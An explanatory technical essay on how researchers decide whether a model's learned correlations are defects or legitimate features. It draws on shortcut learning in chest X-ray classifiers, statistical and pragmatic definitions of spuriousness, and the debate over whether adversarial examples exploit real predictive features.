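# Deciding which learned correlations count as defects and which as legitimate features

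## What does it mean to call a learned correlation a defect?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. The fitted program, or model, uses whatever patterns in the examples help it predict, including patterns nobody meant it to use. Engineers call some of these patterns bugs, shortcuts, biases or hacks, and accept others as knowledge or, occasionally, as discoveries. Both kinds predict the right answer on the examples, so predictive success can't distinguish them, and researchers disagree about what does. A hospital buying a diagnostic model and an engineer repairing one both need grounds for deciding which patterns must be removed and which can stay.

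### Fitting a function to examples

In supervised learning, the standard set-up, a developer collects pairs $(x, y)$: an input, such as an X-ray image, and the correct answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The developer also picks a family of functions, nowadays usually a neural network, whose millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) fix which function it computes. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each wrong or unsure answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters until the average penalty on the examples is low. That average estimates the risk,

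$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

which is the expected penalty when fresh pairs come from the training distribution $P$: the source, with its characteristic frequencies, that supplied the examples. The formula contains no term for how $f$ reaches its answers.

A feature is a measurable pattern in the input that a model can use, or formally, a function from inputs to numbers. Examples include the brightness of an image's top left corner and the size of a white patch over a lung. Two quantities correlate when a change in one tends to go with a change in the other, and a feature is predictive if it correlates with the correct answer on the data in question. A predictive feature is legitimate if people judge the model right to use it for the task, while a learned correlation is a defect if they judge the model wrong to use it, even where it predicts well. The difficulty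 is in determining what this judgement rests on, which these definitions leave open.

A model with enough parameters can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore split their data at random, fit the model on one part and test it on the part they held out. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the result to a contract: a good held-out score supports a promise about average performance on further data from the same source, but not about performance on data from other sources or about which features produced the score.

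That gap matters because many functions fit the same data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, which are using shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or using location. All three also pass the held-out test, because the held-out images had the same arrangement. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. They had wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training images identified shape as the intended rule.

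Geirhos and colleagues call the location rule a shortcut. Only some decision rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass the held-out test; the rest have overfitted. Among the rules that pass, shortcuts are the ones that fail when conditions change, while the intended solution still works. This definition combines failure on different data with departure from what somebody intended. The two coincide for stars and moons but need not coincide in every case. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but is not the rule that people wanted. Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule people wanted is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

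When several rules score equally well on held-out data, which one a model learns can be close to arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only incidental choices such as the random seed. The models' held-out scores were similar, but their behaviour on purpose-built stress tests differed. The researchers distinguish this from a worse case, in which the training data favour the unwanted rule and any model with the best possible held-out score has to use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The best-known example comes from chest X-rays.

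### The pneumonia detector and the metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays could also detect it in another's. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into 70% for training, 10% for tuning (such as deciding when to stop training) and 20% for testing, and kept the Indiana images as an outside test. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together.

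They scored the networks by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
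| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals pooled (bottom row), even though it ranked images no better within either hospital than a network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score was so high because pneumonia was much more common in one collection: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled "pneumonia", against 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of all the pneumonia images, and NIH supplied 80% of the rest. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked each image by its hospital's average rate of pneumonia scored 0.861.

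A network can use such a rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network just to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its predictions highlighted the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, whose appearance was specific to each site.

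Later accounts tend to simplify this finding. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes pneumonia models that rely on the metal tokens. But the heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from the pneumonia detector. Even that network did not need the token, since on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Image processing, compression or scanner type may all leave traces that identify the hospital. There is good evidence that the detector used information about the hospital, but the token is best treated as the most visible of many possible sources of that information, and painting over it would probably have changed little.

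A further experiment linked the gain directly to the hospitals. The researchers drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
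| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. Its performance at Indiana may also have become worse, but this is less certain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide. Surprisingly, in the earlier table, the jointly trained network had the highest Indiana score of the three as well as the inflated score.

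### Four complaints about one token

Suppose a detector raises its estimate whenever the token sits where Mount Sinai's technicians put it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, ask what is wrong with this in the same study and list four possible answers: the token has nothing to do with the task, the rule will not work on scans from other hospitals, no physician would diagnose that way, and a wrong diagnosis may hurt a patient.

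All four complaints seem to apply to the token, which makes it a persuasive example but a poor guide to harder cases, where only some of them apply. Chest drains are one such case. Doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to find the drain instead of the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a detector reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Two of the complaints don't apply here, because hospitals everywhere use drains, and a doctor who sees a drain would also infer a pneumothorax and would usually be right. But Zech and colleagues point out that a model exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. This one remains dangerous because the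 emergency patient who most needs the diagnosis has no drain yet.

Portable scanners are even harder to classify. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which the staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A portable image is therefore some evidence of serious illness, and a doctor might reasonably weigh it. The hospital itself can be defended as evidence in much the same way. Doctors do consider how common a disease is among their patients, and 0.931 is a valid score for someone who only wants to rank the pooled patients of these two hospitals. This defence fails partly because of how the Mount Sinai images were labelled. Software produced the labels from radiologists' reports and marked an image positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites applied. Some of what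 the network learned about Mount Sinai therefore reflected this labelling practice rather than its patients.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that treats pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads as signs of an abnormal chest X-ray. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) is about classifiers that can read the facility code stamped in an image's corner, another form of the token. Outside medicine, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learn to call a search tool on mathematics problems because of an irrelevant cue in the prompt. This behavior appeared when the cue matched the tool in at least 80% of the training examples and largely disappeared at 70% and below.

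Whether a model is using a shortcut can be disputed. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to healthy chest X-rays, and every model tested then changed its estimates for other diseases too. The paper concluded that all the models were probably using shortcuts. This is hard to deny when a model rates a hernia as more likely because the lungs contain fluid. But many lung conditions do occur together, so a clinician who finds one has some reason to suspect another.

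### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers often call a correlation spurious when they mean it is a defect, but the word has an older and narrower meaning in statistics. There, a spurious correlation is an association between two quantities that aren't causally linked, due to chance or to a third factor that influences both. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces the idea to Karl Pearson and G. Udny Yule. Pearson noticed that mixing groups that each show no correlation will produce one, which "may properly be called spurious" (quoted in Judea Pearl's lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*). The pooled X-rays have this structure. If every technician at Mount Sinai puts the token in one place and every technician at NIH puts it in another, its position predicts nothing within either set of X-rays but strongly predicts pneumonia when the two are pooled.

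Even in this narrower sense, the data alone do not show whether a correlation is genuine or spurious. Simon (1954) argued in *Spurious Correlation* that an analyst has to add further variables and assumptions about how they are connected, then ask whether the original two are causally related within that wider system.

A correlation that a statistician would call spurious can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but a model that predicted the tide from the brightness might do reasonably well. Machine-learning researchers mostly want predictions, so they need a different definition of "spurious", and they have not agreed on one.

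Ye and colleagues begin with the statistical meaning and then define a spurious correlation as one between a label and a "non-predictive" attribute. Taken literally, this excludes the token, which predicted pneumonia very well on the pooled data. The definition in *UNMASK* (2026) is too broad instead. It counts any attribute that shifts the probability of a label, so a white patch over the lung would be as spurious as the token. That is a sensible way to find candidates for a person or a further test to sort, but it can't determine which correlations are defects.

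Two other definitions explicitly depend on something outside the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds by the background. The background is spurious if the purpose is to classify birds by their bodies, but for someone classifying the same images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the birds' own features spurious.

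*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features in terms of where the model will be used. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part gives during training, but not during deployment. In the X-ray example, the core part would be the state of the lungs. If the detector will serve Mount Sinai and NIH in the same proportions as before, the token remains informative and is not spurious. The token is spurious if the same detector, trained on the same data, will be used at a hospital where the token's position gives no information about disease.

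### What researchers give as their reasons

Bell, of Slingshot AI, and Wang, a sociologist at McGill University, studied which reasons researchers offer in practice. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for papers on machine learning, language processing and computer vision that matched "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", had at least one citation and were free to read. The search returned 713 papers. From a random sample of 200 they kept 49 as relevant, added 16 that these often cited, and each read and coded all 65. From these papers they derived four justifications, or "pragmatic frames", which match the four complaints about the token. With an assistant, they then applied the scheme to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 qualified, for a total of 287.

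Generalisability was the most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), followed by relevance to the task in 104 (36%), harmfulness in 80 (28%) and likeness to human judgement in 53 (18%). Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition, the one that statisticians would recognise. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a paper could give several reasons.

From this Bell and Wang conclude that what makes a correlation spurious is "rarely a property of the data itself" and more often reflects what the developer or user expected. This is well supported as a description of the literature, with some reservations about the numbers. The search terms favour papers that discuss spuriousness and shortcuts over those that describe the same failures as confounding or invariance, so the causal count may be too low. The coders also applied a finished scheme to the later papers, which made them less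 likely to find a fifth reason, although they did watch for one. Finally, the counts record how researchers argue in print. Some will cite generalisation because it is easy to measure, even if something else troubles them more, and a reason given in 44% of papers could still be wrong.

The data and the model determine that the hospital predicted the label, that the detector's pooled score rose with the difference between hospitals, and that the gain was absent at Indiana. Anyone who expected otherwise was mistaken. Expectations matter when we ask whether any of these facts count against the detector, and some expectations are better founded than others. A developer who expects a model to work in emergency rooms, for example, has a reason beyond mere dislike to object to its reliance on chest drains.

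Relevance, the second most common reason, depends on a task that somebody chose. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that shows a person holding up a fish. Its label is "tench". Because the list of permitted labels includes "scuba diver" but neither "angler" nor "person", only the fish counts as relevant.

The designer's intention therefore replaces relevance as one possible basis for deciding whether a correlation is a defect, and there are four others. A legitimate feature might have to correspond to a concept that people recognise, a requirement challenged particularly by adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. It might have to remain predictive on data from an unfamiliar source. It might need a causal connection to what the model predicts, as the statisticians' usage suggests. Or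 the decision might depend on the harm that results when a model uses the correlation.

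## Are patterns that fool a classifier but predict correctly bugs or features?

An adversarial example is an image altered to make a network mislabel it, and the change can be too small for people to notice. A network may correctly label a photograph as a dog, then confidently label it a cat after an attacker shifts each pixel by a few steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. In 2019, a group at MIT argued that many of these apparent defects arise because networks rely on patterns that correctly predict the label on ordinary images. The dispute that followed was partly about evidence and partly about what the word "bug" means.

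To build such an example, an attacker who knows the network's parameters calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, then changes all the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. The attacker repeats this in small steps, keeping the image within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD). An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong label. Attacks also tend to transfer, meaning an image altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately.

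Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over any other pattern that predicts "dog" equally well. They wrote that most earlier researchers saw adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the very large number of dimensions in an image or by chance fluctuations in a limited training set. If that were right, the errors would have nothing to do with what makes a network accurate, and engineers could remove them without losing anything, either with training that overfits less or by cleaning up the inputs.

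### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Their definitions cover the case of two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. They scale every feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one, and call it $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on the data distribution $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

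$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but doesn't satisfy the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong answer.

Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that, for features that are weighted sums of pixels, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. For a single measurement, the penalty is $\epsilon$, the most an attacker can change the measurement, divided by the measurement's standard deviation. The same attack therefore reduces the usefulness of a pattern that varies little between images more than that of one that varies a lot.

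| | Strong pattern | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across images | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Penalty | 0.1 / 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The faint pattern is the better predictor, so ordinary training will favour it. Under attack it becomes worse than useless. A developer can discourage its use through adversarial training, which replaces the loss on each training image with the worst loss an attacker could cause near that image:

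$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \ell(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Networks trained this way are called robust, and they usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

### Filtering a dataset through a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should produce a more robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter them out. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

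The researchers first trained a robust network and recorded, for each training image, the activity of its last layer before the output, which represents the features the network uses to classify the image. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until the activity it produced in that layer matched the original's, and gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because the starting image had no connection with that label, any feature the robust network doesn't use should no longer predict it. They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on real ones. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

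Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the following accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set. The attack limits are in brightness steps.

| Training data and method | No attack | Limit of 3 steps | Limit of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
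| Robustified images, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing only the training data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the vulnerability can't come entirely from the network's design or the training algorithm. But training on the robustified images gave almost no protection against the stronger attack, while adversarial training still gave a good deal of protection.

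### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify real photographs. They trained an ordinary network and picked a wrong target class for each training image. They altered each image slightly so that the network assigned it to the target class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on only the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

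They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image received a random target. In the deterministic version, the target depended on the true class, so every dog, for instance, became a "cat". They also ran both versions on a restricted set of ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
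| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. A person who learned the ten classes from the altered images in the deterministic version would do worse, because they would have learned the wrong label for each class.

The deterministic result is the stronger evidence even though its accuracy is lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to commentators. Their example has a single visible feature that equals $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker who can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature initially averages zero among them. The attack towards "cat" raises each value by 0.1, so the average becomes 0.1. A network could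 learn the visible feature from this slight correlation and then classify real cats correctly. With deterministic targets, every image labelled "cat" is a dog whose feature has moved only from $-1$ to $-0.9$. A network that learned from this feature would misclassify real animals, so any correct answers have to come from something else.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) confirmed that this leakage occurs by training a classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random version, well above the 10% expected by chance, but only 6.81% after training on the deterministic version. The 23.5% is a lower bound, because more complicated robust features might leak more. So the 63.3% from the random version overstates what non-robust features contribute, but this kind of leakage can't account for the 43.7%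 from the deterministic version.

The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer. If separately trained networks learn the same faint patterns from similar data, a change that reverses those patterns will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the deterministic set, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

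### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues studied the idea exactly in a much simpler problem, where each of two classes is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. The clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier measures distance relative to this spread, so one unit is a long way in a direction where the points hardly vary and a short way where they vary a lot. The attacker's changes are instead measured in ordinary straight-line distance, which ignores the spread.

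Their theorem gives the extra loss that such an attacker can cause. If there are $d$ dimensions and the attacker pays a price $C$ per unit of distance, it is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d.$$

For a fixed total spread, the extra loss is smallest when the spread is the same in every direction, so that the attacker's measure of distance and the data's agree up to scale. With two dimensions and $C=1$, variances of 2 and 2 give an extra loss of 6, while variances of 2.8 and 1.2 give about 36, nearly all of it from the narrow direction. A narrow direction in which the classes differ is a non-robust feature, because a step along it that is short in the attacker's measure is long in the data's.

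In this model, adversarial training makes the learned spread more even, so the classifier relies less on narrow directions, even informative ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, meaning a preference among features that the data don't supply. People choose this preference when they decide which changes count as small, and the features are non-robust only under a "human-selected notion of similarity". Robustness doesn't always require giving up accuracy. In a closely related problem, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

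The theorem concerns two Gaussian clouds, which are far simpler than a set of photographs. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but the case that it operates in real images rests on the experiments. Straight-line distance between pixel values is also a crude substitute for human perception. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values considerably, though few people would notice.

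### The replies in *Distill*

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with the MIT group's replies. According to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently replicated the mislabelling experiment. Nobody reported a failed replication, and the debate after that was mainly about what the results meant.

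Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any pattern that other networks recognise. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the target, each from different random starting parameters. His attack pushed the target towards the wrong label while pushing the other ten towards the right one. He then ran the deterministic experiment with both kinds of attack, shifting each label to the next class.

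| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | After training on the attacks: accuracy on true labels | After training on the attacks: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The two attacks fooled their target network almost equally well. Nakkiran's attack hardly ever fooled other networks, and a network trained on the images it produced learned the shifted labels, as a person would have. The network learned nothing about real images from the altered pixels.

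In the row for standard PGD, the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so the visible content of the images outweighed the hidden patterns. When Nakkiran limited the attacks by straight-line distance instead of by the change to each pixel, the order reversed, with 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues stress that the hidden patterns also outweighed the visible content in their own deterministic experiment. How much a network prefers non-robust features therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack.

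Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. That network changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of only 0.01, but it was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The vulnerability in this problem came from overfitting, which is consistent with the older view.

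Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They say they never intended to claim that "adversarial examples cannot be bugs" or that the dataset is solely responsible for them. They meant that fixing bugs will not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that help classify unaltered images. They added that Nakkiran's attacks support their account of transfer, since the attacks that models learned nothing from were also the ones that didn't transfer. The title of their original paper suggests the stronger claim, and Nakkiran notes that many readers took it that way. But the narrower claim is enough to show that the older view is not a complete explanation.

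Nakkiran also called the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature $f$, one can define another function $f'$ that equals $f$ on every image the data distribution can produce and has the opposite sign on images just outside it. The two are equally useful, but an attacker who can move an image off the distribution can reverse the sign of $f'$. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset by being told that it has them. Ruling out contrived functions like $f'$ requires specifying which functions a network can realistically learn, and the definition then no longer depends on the data alone.

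Goh found a related weakness while studying linear features. None of the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs was both highly useful and non-robust, but he could construct such features in two ways. The first was to add together many weak, fragile features. If 100 features each have a correlation of only 0.1 with the label and their errors are independent, their sum has a correlation of about 0.7. The second was to contaminate a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its predictive value comes from the robust part.

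The deterministic experiment can separate ensembles from contaminated features, which the formal definition can't do. An attack on a contaminated feature reverses only the useless part. The useful part still indicates the original class, but the image now has the wrong label, so a network trained on such images would fail on real ones. The networks in the experiment did not fail. Goh found this surprising and said that finding a definition that captures the difference is an open problem. The MIT group agreed that their experiments show more than their definitions express, so the experiments are the better guide to what they discovered.

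Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered another explanation, distillation, which transfers what an old network has learned to a new one by training the new one on the old one's outputs. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, he used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, and a dress, for example, was labelled "8". A new network trained only on those labelled pictures recognised real digits with 91% accuracy.

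Wallace concluded that this kind of learning doesn't need adversarial changes, because the wrong labels already carry information about the network that produced them. The MIT group replied that this was close to their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network trained on that label would learn the same association. But that association would help on real images only if green backgrounds do predict frogs. They also pointed to Nakkiran's attacks, where the labels agreed with the original network's answers just as well, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Distillation describes well how the information reaches the second network, but not what the information is. In the deterministic experiment, most of it must be something people don't see.

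### Fragments of visible patterns

"Something that people don't see" could mean a statistical oddity of the dataset, unrelated to the objects in the pictures, or a small piece of something visible. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found evidence for the second possibility in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained networks on the two mislabelled sets, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should remain. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been at chance, or below chance for the deterministic set.

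On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the network trained on the deterministic set scored between 22% and 24% on images filtered through robust networks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 11% to 14%, only slightly above the 10% expected by chance. Springer and colleagues infer that some non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The filtered images may still contain some non-robust features, but the result makes it harder to assume that a feature is alien just because the change that exploits it looks like noise.

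### Useful to which learner?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features should be called "useful". Earlier tests had all used supervised learning. Li and colleagues added three ways to train a network on images without labels, in which it learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

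Li and colleagues used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build one dataset from a robust network's features and another from an ordinary network's. For each of four training methods, they divided the accuracy obtained from the constructed images by the accuracy obtained from natural ones. They defined a feature's cross-paradigm usefulness as the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, even though the two had been almost equally useful in supervised learning. Attacks transferred well between different supervised designs but poorly between training methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

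Non-robust features taken from a supervised network would naturally favour supervised learning, so they also extracted features from networks trained by the other three methods. Those did not carry over either. Their requirement that a "real" feature be useful to many kinds of learner is harder to justify. A network that fills in missing patches can ignore a faint pattern that contributes little to the picture, however well that pattern predicts the label. The low ratio is evidence that these methods don't pick up the pattern, but the pattern still correlates with the label, and a supervised network can use it on images it has never seen.

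Li and colleagues also tested the robustified data with AutoAttack, a stronger and more reliable set of attacks than PGD. When the attacks could change images by up to four brightness steps, a network trained on the robustified images was about 12% accurate. They took this as a sign that data alone can't make a network robust, and that vulnerabilities in the model need separate treatment.

### Telling one network's quirks from patterns in the data

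If some attacks exploit features and others exploit bugs, it should be possible to count them. Crawford and colleagues define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that doesn't work by adding or removing non-robust features. To detect one, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and average their outputs. They measure how far this average moves between the original image and the attacked one, and divide by how far it typically moves between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack shifts the other networks' average output about as much as replacing a dog with a cat would. A result near 0 means that the attack affects only the attacked network.

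They counted how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.10.

| Attack limit (brightness steps) | Share below 0.10, ordinary training | Share below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest attacks exploited bugs, while nearly all of the strongest used patterns that the other networks shared. The older view and the view of Ilyas and colleagues each describe some attacks well, and the share each describes depends on how much the attacker can change.

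The distinction also matters in practice. The last column shows networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which aims to keep their loss low when their parameters change slightly. This removed many of the bugs, but the smallest change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Bugs are also easily disrupted. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated images attacked by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct label 86% of the time, whereas 95% of standard attacks still worked after the same changes.

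The measure assumes that networks of the same design, trained on the same data, learn the same predictive patterns. If they also share a mistake caused by their design, the measure will count it as a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will fail for some designs and datasets, and that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum.

Crawford and colleagues also disagree with Li and colleagues about why training on robustified data gives so little protection against attacks. Most successful attacks on networks trained with those data exploited shared patterns, and few were bugs. The networks had apparently gone back to using non-robust features, which they could extract from images meant to contain only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes the images as well as on the dataset. This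 conclusion supports Nakkiran's complaint about the definition, although they otherwise accept much of the theory.

### Interference inside the network

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store what they learn. A layer represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activity, and the strength of activity along it indicates how much of the feature is present. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but networks often represent many more features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once, as is usual in natural images.

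In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that attackers exploit the interference between overlapping features. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. Raising each feature by 0.2 raises the reading for "cat" by $50\times0.1\times0.2=1$, although no single change is large. The alteration looks like noise because the 50 features may have nothing to do with cats or with one another.

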